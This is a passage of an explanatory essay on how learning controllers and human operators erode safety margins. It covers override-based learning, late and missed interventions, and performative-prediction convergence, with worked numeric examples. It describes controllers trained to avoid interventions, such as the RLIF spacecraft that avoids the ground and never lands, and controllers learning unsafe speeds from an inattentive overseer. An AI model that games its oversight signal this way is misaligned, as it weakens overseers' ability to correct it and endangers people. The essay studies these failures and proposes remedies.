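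A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these loops combine. Suppose the safety boundary is at 20 and the operating point stays halfway between the marginal and efficiency boundaries, except for a 25-point dip once a year. After each harmless dip, the marginal boundary moves to the lowest point reached, and the efficiency boundary moves down by 5.

| Year | Efficiency boundary | Marginal boundary | Operating point | Lowest point of the dip |
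|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 35 |
| 2 | 75 | 35 | 55 | 30 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 65 | 25 | 45 | 20 (accident) |

The dips never get bigger, but the fourth causes an accident. If neither boundary moved, every dip would stop at 35. If only the marginal boundary moved, the dips would gradually get lower but never fall below 30. If only the efficiency boundary moved and the organisation kept the marginal boundary at 40, the accident would come in year 7 instead of year 4. In this example, performance pressure produces lasting drift when managers keep tightening the efficiency target. A hospital that has gone solid faces a different danger because its dips get bigger, and a dip of 40 points would cause an accident in the first year.

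The example leaves out the burst of safety effort that follows a near miss in the full simulation. Nizar and colleagues included it and treated workload as a separate pressure. Their version averaged 13.1 accidents over 15 simulated years when managers saw only some of the crew's dips, and 7.8 when managers saw them all, with 100 runs of each case.

The simulated operation seems to have drifted early and then settled into a pattern of repeated accidents. With poorly informed managers, there were 0.40 accidents in one-year runs and 3.12 in four-year runs, so the later three years added about 0.9 each on average. The yearly figure then stayed almost the same up to year 15. Fully informed managers reduced the later rate to between 0.5 and 0.6 a year but did not prevent the drift. These numbers don't predict accidents on real ships, because the model's values are assumptions. The benefit of better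 information is also partly built into the model, since its managers can respond only to dips they see.

*Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, which sets out the equations of a simulation of industrial disasters, contains a similar condition for drift:

yearly loss of safety = (target output − actual output) / target output × current safety level / delay in years

If a plant produces 90% of its target and the delay is 10 years, safety falls by 1% a year. At 95% of the target it falls by 0.5%, and this kind of drift stops once the plant reaches the target. Pressure for output does lasting damage only if the target stays out of reach, for example because managers raise it whenever the plant gets close.

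In the same model, as common failures become rarer, the regulator sees less risk, trusts the company more and agrees to weaker protection against rare disasters. Automation that prevents common failures could have this effect even if it does nothing to prevent disasters.

### Reasonable trade or unnoticed erosion?

Using some of a safety gain to increase output can be reasonable, but a company has to know its new accident risk to judge whether it is. Suppose a company carries out a million operations a year with 10 serious accidents, and new equipment cuts the risk to 2 per million. The company then doubles its output with the same staff, and the risk rises to 3 per million. It now has 6 accidents a year instead of 10, which many people would accept in return for the extra output, especially if that output is medical care. But if the risk actually rises to 6 per million, the company will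 have 12 accidents a year, more than the original 10.

A clean accident record can't show whether an organisation has traded safety for output or smaller crews. A site that carries out 10,000 operations a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 risk of an accident, has about a 90% chance of a year without accidents. If a staff cut doubles the risk, the chance is still about 82%, so a manager could easily take the next accident-free year as proof that the cut was safe.

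Direct measurements of margin, such as how long alarms go unattended, how many beds are free at the busiest hour, or how closely aircraft hold their height, would be more useful. They should cover bad days as well as average ones. In the control-room example, the average time per alarm was the same before the software was introduced and after the staff cut. Only a test with the software switched off would show that the time per alarm without it had halved.

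Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, warns that monitoring based on shares of a total can fail to distinguish a safe trade-off from growing risk. For example, maintenance could fall from 20% to 15% of working hours because a plant neglected it, or because total hours rose from 100 to 133 while maintenance stayed at 20. The second case may be harmless, unless the extra work also wears out the machines faster.

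Documents from before the change can show whether anyone openly accepted a smaller safety margin. They should state the minimum margin, how the company will measure it and who agreed to it, including people who bear the risk without sharing the profit. If the company later lowers the minimum because nothing has gone wrong, without new evidence about the risk, this suggests that the margin is eroding. A difference between what managers believe about the work and what the people on duty report in confidence also suggests erosion.

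Staff also need time to investigate odd events. Marcus and Nichols followed two nuclear power facilities over several years for *On the Edge* (2018) and found that how attention, knowledge and resources were distributed affected whether people recognised potential problems. A company that cuts the staff who investigate warnings may therefore record fewer warnings and see that as a reason to cut more staff.

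## What does a controller learn when nobody overrides it?

Many methods of learning from overrides also use the much longer periods when the operator does nothing, and engineers can design a controller to infer from these periods that there are no problems. The quiet periods are good evidence that the controller is doing well when the operator is watching closely, but the controller still learns from them after the operator has stopped watching, when they are evidence of very little.

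### How silence becomes training data

In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, described a method on which several later ones build. It works in rounds:

1. The controller drives while a person watches, ready to take over.
2. If the person takes over, the method marks the last stretch before the takeover as bad. It can also mark the first moments afterwards as bad, because the car is still in trouble then.
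3. It stores what the person did as an example to copy.
4. It marks everything the controller did before the bad stretch as good enough.
5. The controller retrains on all the data collected so far, and the next round begins.

Retraining adjusts a cost function, which gives each possible action in each situation a number, higher for worse actions. It tries to meet three conditions as closely as possible. Actions marked good enough should have a cost no higher than a threshold B, and actions marked bad should have a cost above B. Where the person was in control, the person's action should have a lower cost than any alternative. The controller then always takes the action with the lowest cost.

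Learning from the absence of overrides is attractive because nobody has to label anything. In DAgger, an older method, an expert gives the correct action for every situation the controller gets into, which is slow and tiring. A variant, HG-DAgger, lets the expert take over at will, but it learns only from the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues argued that this teaches a car how to recover from the edge of a track but not how to stay near the middle. With their own method, a controller learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of human driving, or about one minute.

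Spencer and colleagues' method assumes that the person never takes over while the controller is doing well enough, and always takes over as soon as it isn't. They left the effects of trust and of differences between experts for later research.

### How many bad states pass as acceptable?

Suppose a controller passes through 1,000 states, 900 acceptable and 100 bad. The operator never overrides an acceptable state but may miss some bad ones.

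| | Operator catches 95% | Operator catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad states overridden | 95 | 40 |
| Bad states marked acceptable | 5 | 60 |
| All states marked acceptable | 905 | 960 |
| Share of those that are bad | about 0.6% | about 6% |

Only 6% of the labels are wrong, but they all concern bad states, where correct labels matter most. If one bad state keeps recurring, such as a gap too short for a wet road, it gets the right label 95% of the time with the attentive operator but only 40% of the time with the inattentive one. A controller that followed the more common label would learn to avoid the short gap with the attentive operator and to keep it with the inattentive one.

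The number of overrides also falls from 95 to 40, which would look like a 58% improvement although the controller is no better.

Real operators sometimes override a controller that is working well. If the inattentive operator also overrode 10% of the acceptable states, the share of bad states among those marked acceptable would rise only slightly, to about 7%. But 90 of the 130 states marked bad would be acceptable, so the controller would learn to avoid good behaviour as well as repeat bad behaviour.

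What the controller learns also depends on which bad states the operator misses. If the misses are random, every kind of bad state gets a correct label now and then. But an operator who looks away only on quiet motorways may never correct the controller there, even if their average catch rate is high. Since people tend to check least where automation has proved reliable, clustered misses seem more likely than random ones.

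### Late overrides

Operators can be inconsistent about when to step in even when they are watching. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would have intervened. More than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second, and for one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. After the first viewing the operators knew what was coming, so inattention probably explains little of this variation.

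Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, represent lateness with an override threshold, α. The operator adds up the controller's recent errors and takes over when the total passes the threshold:

take over if (sum of error costs over the last w steps) > α

If a drifting car adds one unit of error at each step, an operator with a threshold of 3 takes over at the fourth step, and one with a threshold of 10 takes over at the eleventh. A single serious error can exceed either threshold immediately.

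Zhu and colleagues expect the threshold to rise as the controller improves, because operators come to trust it to recover from small mistakes. They built this rise into their experiments by telling the human experts to tolerate more as training went on, so the experiments can't show that it happens by itself. But some delays arose without instruction. Sometimes the experts didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. In some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

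Late overrides teach a controller to recover from errors but not to avoid them. If a robot veers off its path and the operator takes over just before it hits a tree, the controller learns how to miss a tree at the last moment, rather than how to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid robot, using software as the expert and equal amounts of data from prompt and late overrides. The robot trained on late overrides failed about three times as often.

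To correct for delay, Zhu and colleagues ask the expert to rate how late each override came, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that has happened or that the expert can't prevent. The method then compares pairs of driving stretches. A stretch that led an expert with an override threshold of 3 to take over was probably worse than one that an expert with a threshold of 3 or lower let pass. If the expert who let the stretch pass had a higher threshold, the method draws no conclusion. The absence of an override is therefore stronger evidence of acceptable driving when the expert's threshold is low. From these comparisons, the method learns a penalty for each action and trains the car to keep penalties low, including in situations where nobody took over.

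The table gives results for a simulated four-lane highway. A run failed if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Distance and speed are in the simulator's own units.

| Method | Distance | Runs that failed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues' method | 130 | 100% | 2.77 |
| HG-DAgger, expert's actions only | 510 | 85% | 2.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues' correction | 928 | 34% | 2.23 |
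| The same with imprecise delay ratings | 706 | 58% | 2.20 |

Spencer and colleagues' method produced the fastest car of the four, and that car failed on every run. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the method rewarding whatever doesn't lead to an override. When overrides come late, the method treats some of the dangerous driving before them as acceptable. This is fairly direct evidence that a controller can learn to drive too fast from the absence of overrides, although only in a simple simulator.

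The correction also used more information than the other methods. Besides the delay ratings, it used unsupervised drives in which the software automatically recorded each crash. Without those drives, 50% of runs failed. The correction's advantage was smaller on two other tasks. At a roundabout, 24% of runs failed with the correction and 30% with Spencer and colleagues' method. For a left turn across traffic, 40% failed with the correction and 44% with their method.

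The delay ratings help only if the operator eventually notices the problem, because without an override there is nothing to rate. The unsupervised drives address inattention, since crashes are recorded whether or not anyone is watching, but a company can let cars crash freely only in simulation.

### A car that learns its driver's speed

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested a learning speed control from Porsche with 43 people in a driving simulator. The ordinary version reads speed limits and map data, slows for bends and never sets a target speed above the limit. The learning version stores a target speed for every point on a route and updates it after each drive.

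The algorithm treats a pedal press as a late reaction, so it extends the speed change backward along the road by half the length of the intervention, up to three seconds of driving. It also treats the press as an overcorrection, so it averages the driver's speed with its own and smooths the result. If the driver instead changes the set speed with the control lever, the algorithm copies the change without averaging.

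Suppose the target is 80 km/h and the driver accelerates to 90. The next target is 85. If the driver goes up to 90 again, the target becomes 87.5, and so on toward 90. But if the driver always wanted to go 10 km/h faster than the car, the target would rise by 5 km/h after every drive.

Here, the stored speed stays the same if the driver doesn't override it. The car doesn't mark that speed as good, but a speed it learned on one hurried morning would remain until the driver corrected it. The car also learned from accidental inputs, which the affected drivers found difficult and irritating to undo.

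Drivers preferred the learning version. Their average satisfaction with its speeds was 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.06 for the ordinary version, and 40 of the 43 rated its speeds higher. The share of driving time with an override in effect fell from 55% to 23%, partly because the learning version carried forward earlier changes to the set speed and did not count them again as overrides. Everyone also drove the ordinary version first, so familiarity with the simulator may have improved the learning version's results.

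The satisfaction ratings suggest that drivers overrode less because the car suited them better, not because they had stopped paying attention. Each driver took part for only an hour, so the study could not show whether attention would fade over months of use. Drivers can also be satisfied with a speed that is unsafe.

Schwager and colleagues don't report an average learned speed, so it is unclear whether the drivers as a group made the car faster. But the car could learn to break the speed limit. Even when the display showed a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h, it could drive faster or slower because of earlier interventions. An example from real roads suggests how. One driver pressed the accelerator four times as the car slowed for two successive lower limits, and later explained that the car should have slowed later and more smoothly. The ordinary version reaches the new limit exactly at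 the sign, so a car that slowed later would pass the sign too fast.

The algorithm extends changes less far backward near sharp bends, as a safety measure. Schwager and colleagues also propose that a production version should first work out why the driver intervened and learn only from interventions the driver makes consistently. This would filter out accidents and one-off decisions, but the system would still learn from a driver who consistently speeds.

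### Moving the correction earlier

If drivers take over late, engineers can edit the recordings so that the correction starts sooner. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving While Deployed* with 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. For the moments before each takeover, their software generates alternative paths, including the driver's own correction started 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and variations on paths the car had planned. A scoring model trained partly on expert driving ranks the alternatives. If the best alternative scores clearly higher than the path the car took, it replaces that path in the training data.

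Ren and colleagues tested driving models in reconstructions of difficult real traffic situations. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of them, a model trained to copy the recorded takeovers in 75.3%, and one trained on the edited recordings in 81.6%. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car, so success rates on the road may differ.

The method also deals with unnecessary takeovers, because the scoring model can rate the car's original plan above the driver's correction. But it edits only the six seconds before a takeover. If a driver never noticed a dangerous stretch, that stretch stays in the training data as an example to copy. Ren and colleagues tried a looser version that could replace any stretch when the car was driving itself, whenever an alternative scored even slightly higher. In that comparison, it succeeded 79.4% of the time, against 81.4%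 for the stricter version. So editing stretches without a takeover as well is not an easy fix, at least with this scoring model.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses data from before the takeover. Its driving model writes out a plan before it acts, so the researchers add a written warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision, to the second before each takeover. On average, the time left before a possible collision was about 12% longer than with the original model. A rule-based program took over when, for example, it predicted a collision within one second. Because that program had full information about the simulated traffic and was never distracted, the study tests a remedy for late overrides but not for missing ones.

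### Modelling the decision to override

Another approach is to ask why the operator did nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision as a comparison. The operator weighs how much better their own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, and subtracts the effort of taking over:

probability of override = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − effort)

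Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the operator's action is better by 2 units and taking over takes 1 unit of effort, the probability of an override is Φ(1), or 84%. If taking over takes 3 units of effort, the probability falls to Φ(−1), or 16%. The absence of an override is therefore weaker evidence of good performance when overriding takes more effort, and a controller that uses the model can allow for this.

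Overtrust has the same effect in the formula. If the effort is 1 unit but the operator wrongly expects the robot to do as well as they would, the probability is again 16%, even though the robot's next action will be 2 units worse. Korkmaz and Bıyık rule this case out by assuming that operators have an accurate picture of what the robot will do. Their model can therefore correct for operators who see a problem and don't think it worth the effort, but not for those who don't expect one.

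In a study with 10 people supervising a robot arm, the model predicted overrides better than a general-purpose neural network. The participants had just watched the robot attempt the task three times, so they probably had a fair idea of what it could do. Someone who has used a system for a year without a failure may have a less accurate idea of what it can do.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that the model accounts only for the current moment, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot will recover. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots over about 200,000 steps. The quality of the robot's action at a given moment was nearly the same whether or not people overrode it. A lack of progress over a longer period prompted them to step in.

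If drivers behave the same way, they will be quicker to correct a car that drives too slowly than one that makes good time but follows too closely. The controller would then get plenty of data on excessive caution and little on small safety margins. This is speculative, because a stalled robot in a simulation is annoying but harmless, and drivers do brake when they are frightened.

### When avoiding overrides becomes the goal

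Some methods train the controller to avoid being overridden. *RLIF* (2023) penalizes the controller whenever the operator steps in and gives no other reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) used RLIF to train a simulated spacecraft to land, with an overseer that intervened only if the craft came down too fast near the ground. The craft learned to avoid every override by staying away from the ground, so it never completed a landing.

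In that case the controller became useless but not dangerous. Many behaviors can avoid overrides, so overrides alone can't identify the right one. If the overseer objects to every departure from the best action, only one behavior avoids overrides. The less the overseer objects to, the more behaviors do, and with an inattentive operator some of them will be unsafe.

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, called RIFT, starts from a controller that already has some idea of the task. At each step it adds two penalties:

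penalty = (1 if overridden, otherwise 0) + ω × (departure from the original controller's behaviour)

The weight ω is small, so the controller still prioritises avoiding overrides. Among the behaviours that avoid them, it chooses one close to its original behaviour. In the landing task, this version learned to land.

RIFT performed well when overrides were late or missed. When overrides came 32 steps late, the craft landed successfully in 99% of attempts with RIFT, compared with 1% with RLIF. When the overseer ignored 95% of the steps that called for an override, RIFT succeeded 97% of the time and RLIF 53%.

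This last result offers only limited reassurance about inattention, because the overseer was a program that missed steps at random, independently at each step. If a craft spent 50 steps in a bad state, an overseer with a 5% chance of acting at each step would intervene at least once 92% of the time. A driver looking at a phone misses all 50 steps, and may do so on the same stretch of road every day. Pronovost and colleagues did not test misses of that kind, or human operators.

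RIFT should still offer some protection against them. When nobody overrides the controller, the second penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. This protection is only as good as the original controller, and it requires comparing every update with that original. If engineers compared each update with the previous version instead, the reference would move with the controller.

Any full remedy for inattention needs evidence that doesn't come from the operator's overrides. For example, a company could have reviewers check a random sample of the states its software had marked acceptable. In the earlier calculation, a sample of 500 would contain about 31 bad states if the operator had caught 40% of all bad states, and about 3 if the operator had caught 95%. The reviewers would have to do some of the labelling that learning from overrides was meant to avoid, but far less than if they labelled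 every drive.

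## When does repeated retraining on changed human behaviour settle?

A controller could still go wrong even if reviewers corrected every label, because operators adapt to each version and the next version is trained on their changed behaviour. Retraining may keep changing the controller in response indefinitely, or the controller may eventually stop changing.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic app that predicts a road will be quiet can make its prediction wrong by sending too many drivers there. A learning controller makes performative predictions if it estimates what operators will accept and its settings affect what they accept.

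### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the behaviour it produces leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error after people had reacted to it. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people are using it:

- Stable: θ has the lowest average error of any model on D(θ).
- Optimal: θ has a lower average error on D(θ) than any other model θ′ has on its own data, D(θ′).

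Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the forecast to show that a stable forecast may not be the one with the lowest error. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads exactly 75% of the time (70 + 0.2 × 25). But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The error is lower because the higher forecast biases the coin further towards heads, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

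Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning people's behaviour from steering it. A controller could likewise reduce its errors by making operators more predictable, whether or not that made them safer.

Engineers can check stability fairly easily by collecting data with the current model in use, retraining, and seeing whether any other model fits those data better. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would have to know how people would react to every alternative (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. A stable model can still be a poor one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that forecasts can match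 the outcomes they produce and still have the highest error of any model after people react.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of behaviour to the model. It limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average shift that would turn one into the other.
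- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, the function that scores the model's errors. If γ is large, the loss curves up steeply on both sides of the best setting.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit.

The proof follows a small difference through one round of retraining. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of the settings, the two retrained models can differ by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, every round brings the model closer to the stable point:

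distance after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × starting distance

With a ratio of 0.5, at most 3% of the starting distance remains after five rounds. With a ratio of 0.9, up to 59% may remain.

Retraining can fail to settle if any of the theorem's conditions does not hold. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is linear, so the best setting is always at one end of the allowed range. Retraining then switches the setting between the two ends forever, however weakly people react.

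### A plant that settles past its limit

Suppose a controller sets the loading of a plant, measured as a percentage of the safe limit, and operators get used to whatever loading they work with. On average, they accept

accepted loading = 30 + b × current loading

At each retraining, the controller adopts this average as its new setting. The average minimises squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so the theorem requires b to be less than 1. The loading stops changing at 30 / (1 − b), where the accepted and current loadings are equal.

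| Retraining | b = 0.5 | b = 0.75 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1st | 55 | 67.5 | 80 |
| 2nd | 57.5 | 80.6 | 110 |
| 3rd | 58.8 | 90.5 | 140 |
| 4th | 59.4 | 97.9 | 170 |
| 5th | 59.7 | 103.4 | 200 |
| Long run | 60 | 120 | never settles |

With b = 0.75, the theorem's condition holds and retraining converges, but the plant's loading passes the safe limit at the fifth retraining and settles 20% above it. Retraining settles below the limit only if b is less than 0.7, and for any b between 0.7 and 1 it settles at an unsafe loading.

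In this example, the optimal model is also at 120, where the controller's setting exactly matches the operators' average, so searching for it instead would not help. The loss measures disagreement between controller and operators and does not include the safe limit.

Real operators who could see the limit clearly might refuse to go past 100, in which case b would fall as the loading rose. The example is more realistic when the limit is hard to see, as in Rasmussen's account of drift.

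### Predicting and changing the end point

Engineers may be able to work out where retraining is heading before it gets there. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that, for a response of this form, two successive retrainings are enough:

b = second change / first change

In the middle column of the table, the loading rises by 17.5 and then by 13.1, which gives b = 0.75. Engineers could therefore calculate that the loading would settle at 120 when it was still at 81.

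The estimate is easily distorted, though. If higher demand had raised the accepted loading by another 3 points at the second retraining, the ratio would have been 0.92 and the predicted end point 273. Hardt notes that if people's response changes over time, the ratio no longer isolates b unless engineers know something about how it changes.

Hardt also shows that a penalty on large settings can make retraining converge even when b is above 1. With a penalty of strength δ, the rule becomes

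new loading = (30 + b × current loading) / (1 + δ)

With b = 1.2 and no penalty, the loading rises without limit. It settles at 150 with a penalty of 0.4 and at 75 with a penalty of 0.6. A penalty may therefore be strong enough to make the loading settle but too weak to keep it at a safe level, and engineers can't choose a safe penalty without a good estimate of b.

Hardt calls the part of people's response that doesn't depend on the model the stable signal. In the plant example, this is the 30. If b is the same everywhere, retraining preserves the ranking of these signals but not their size. A plant whose crew has a signal of 30 will then settle at a higher loading than one whose crew has a signal of 20, but we can't tell from either result how hard the plants should run. If b differs, the ranking can reverse. For example, the first plant would settle at 60 with b = 0.5, and the second at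 80 with b = 0.75.

A controller with many interacting settings is harder to analyse. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone, and researchers don't expect to find a fast general method for computing one. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that a stronger penalty can remove the meaningful stable points.

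### Operators who react late or remember

The basic theorem assumes that people respond only to the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends it to people who react late or whose behaviour depends on what they did before.

A delay in operators' response slows convergence but doesn't change the condition for it. Suppose half the operators respond to the current loading and the other half to the previous one. With b = 0.75, the plant's loading still approaches 120, but it crosses the limit at the seventh retraining instead of the fifth. Engineers have longer to notice the drift, although each step is smaller.

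Memory can be more serious. In an example that Brown and colleagues give, people respond to the current model and, equally strongly, to their own earlier behaviour. For the plant, this would mean

accepted loading = 30 + b × current loading + b × loading accepted last time

The controller has just set the current loading to what operators accepted last time, so the last two terms are equal and the feedback doubles to 2b. With b = 0.4, the plant would settle at 50 without memory but at 150 with it. With b = 0.5 and memory, it would never settle. Brown and colleagues' general condition, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, is stricter than the original because of this extra feedback.

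Memory does less harm if it only slows change. If operators moved a tenth of the way from their old habits toward their new response in each round, the plant would reach the same end point as without memory, but more slowly. An operator who has run a plant at 80 for a year might be slow to change, or might see 80 as a reason to accept 90, and it is unclear which is more common.

Engineers could also wait for people's behaviour to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues tried this in a simulation of loan applicants in which some groups reacted later than others. At low and moderate sensitivity, waiting reduced the number of retrainings but increased the total time. Waiting would not move the plant's stable point.

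### Sudden changes in behaviour

Operators may react abruptly to a small change in loading, for example if it sets off an alarm. Suppose they accept a loading of 90 when the current loading is below 70, but only 50 once it reaches 70 and the alarm sounds. No loading is stable, because operators never accept the current one, and the controller would alternate between 50 and 90 indefinitely.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe a real jump of this kind in Wisconsin's public schools, where students' likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at the predicted score below which schools offer extra help.

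Farina and Perdomo solve this by keeping every model and picking one at random each time, instead of using only the latest. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produced. One way to create a stable mixture is to retrain on all the data collected so far, as Spencer and colleagues' method of learning from overrides does. In the plant with the alarm, the loading would then go from 50 to 90, 70, 63, 70, 66 and 70, and converge to 70.

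The proof assumes nothing about how people respond, so it holds even if they remember every earlier model. It assumes that errors stay within fixed bounds, which for the plant with b = 1 requires a cap on the loading. Retraining on all past data slows the rise in loading, to 80, 95 and 105 instead of 80, 110 and 140, but the loading still reaches the cap. It then counts as stable, because no permitted setting matches the operators better. Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning methods don't cause runaway feedback. But in this plant, safety would depend entirely on the level of the cap.

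### Several learners at once

Operators often work with more than one learning system, and each system's data may depend on what the others do. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) uses a joint condition for convergence: the squares of the learners' individual ratios, εβ/γ, must add up to less than 1. Two learners with ratios of 0.6 meet this condition with a total of 0.72, but adding a third raises the total to 1.08, even though each learner would converge alone. Retraining might still converge with all three, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

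Learners that meet the condition can still push each other past a limit. Suppose one crew runs two units of a plant, and for each unit it accepts

accepted loading = 30 + 0.5 × this unit's loading + 0.3 × the other unit's loading

The total is 0.68, so retraining converges. If one unit's controller stays frozen at 50, the other settles at 90, but both units settle at 150 when both controllers learn. Engineers who tested each controller with the other frozen would have found both safe.

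Cars might interact similarly if short gaps in surrounding traffic make a driver's own short gap feel normal. Farina and Perdomo extended their result on mixtures to any number of learners, but the extended result also guarantees only stability, not safety.

### Do the assumptions hold for human operators?

The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This assumption fails for most modern controllers because they use neural networks. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is. The assumption about people's responses suits operators, who see what the controller does but not its parameters.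 However, the result requires a stricter limit on how people's behaviour can change.

The assumption that the same model always produces the same behaviour is harder to defend. After a year with a controller, an operator may trust it more and have less practice working without it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by Góis and colleagues in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust and so change how they respond. Theories that include such changes describe real operators more closely, but they have more quantities to estimate.

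The basic theorem also assumes that the controller sees everyone's behaviour in full, whereas a car may learn from one driver. Perdomo and colleagues' version for limited samples allows people to be only half as sensitive, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables recorded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) showed that retraining can also go wrong when outcomes are visible only for the cases a model accepts. Override data may have a similar gap, since they show the operator's preferred action only when the operator steps in.

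A controller's existing users can also be a poor guide to how other people will behave. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. A controller might therefore work badly for a new crew even if it suits one that has used it for years.

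None of these theorists measured sensitivity in people who run machines, and a published figure is hard to find. The simulations by Perdomo and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues used real credit records, but the researchers chose how strongly the applicants would react. Brown and colleagues saw no clear way to verify sensitivity in practice. They advised reading their guarantees to mean that retraining is a sensible method if people are not too sensitive.

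For a single setting, researchers could at least estimate an average b. They might randomly assign drivers a cruise-control gap of 1.5 or 2 seconds for six months, then let them choose their own. If the two groups then chose 1.6 and 1.8 seconds on average, the 0.5-second difference in assigned gap would have produced a 0.2-second difference in preferred gap, so b would be 0.4.

A driver with a fixed preference has a b of 0. So would a driver who kept to a constant target level of risk, as Wilde supposed drivers do, as long as the risk at each gap stayed the same. A driver who always wants to go 10 km/h faster than the car has a b of 1.

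## Does the joint system approach the limit faster than either part alone?

An operator and a learning controller can each use up safety margin without affecting the other. Their losses then add up, and engineers could find the total by testing each part separately. The joint system loses more than this total only if each side responds to the other's losses by using up more margin itself.

### A model with two reactions

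Let h be the margin that the operator uses up and c the margin that the controller uses up, in the same arbitrary units:

h = 10 + p × c

c = 10 + q × h

Each side uses up 10 units alone. The number p measures how strongly the operator reacts to the controller, and q measures how strongly the controller reacts to the operator. If neither reacts, the total is 20. If p is 0.5 and q is 0, the operator uses up 15 units and the controller 10, for a total of 25. The total is also 25 if p is 0 and q is 0.5.

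If both react with a strength of 0.5, each first responds to the other's original 10 units, then to the other's 15, and so on.

| Round | Operator | Controller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 35 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 |
| Long run | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the first round, each reaction adds 5 units, just as it would alone, so the combined effect looks additive. It exceeds the sum of the separate effects only from the second round on. If the pair started with 32 units of margin, it would appear safe in a trial that ended after one round, but would cross the limit in the second.

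In the long run, provided that the reactions settle,

total = (20 + 10p + 10q) / (1 − p × q)

The numerator is the total engineers would predict by adding the separate effects. Dividing by 1 − p × q accounts for how the reactions affect each other.

| p | q | Only operator reacts | Only controller reacts | Separate effects added up | Both react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 22 | 22 | 24 | 25 |
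| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 28 | 28 | 36 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 40 | no limit |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 16 |

The two reactions barely reinforce each other when both are weak, but they can nearly triple the predicted loss when both are strong. Once p times q reaches 1, the total grows without limit, much as the plant's loading did when b reached 1 in the convergence theorem.

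In the last row, the controller backs off as the operator pushes. The operator reacts just as before, but the total falls to 16, less than the pair would use up if neither reacted.

Real reactions are unlikely to be linear, but the model shows that no single answer holds for all learning controllers. Whether the joint system approaches the limit faster than either part alone depends on the signs and strengths of two reactions, which have to be measured.

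### Compensation has the wrong sign

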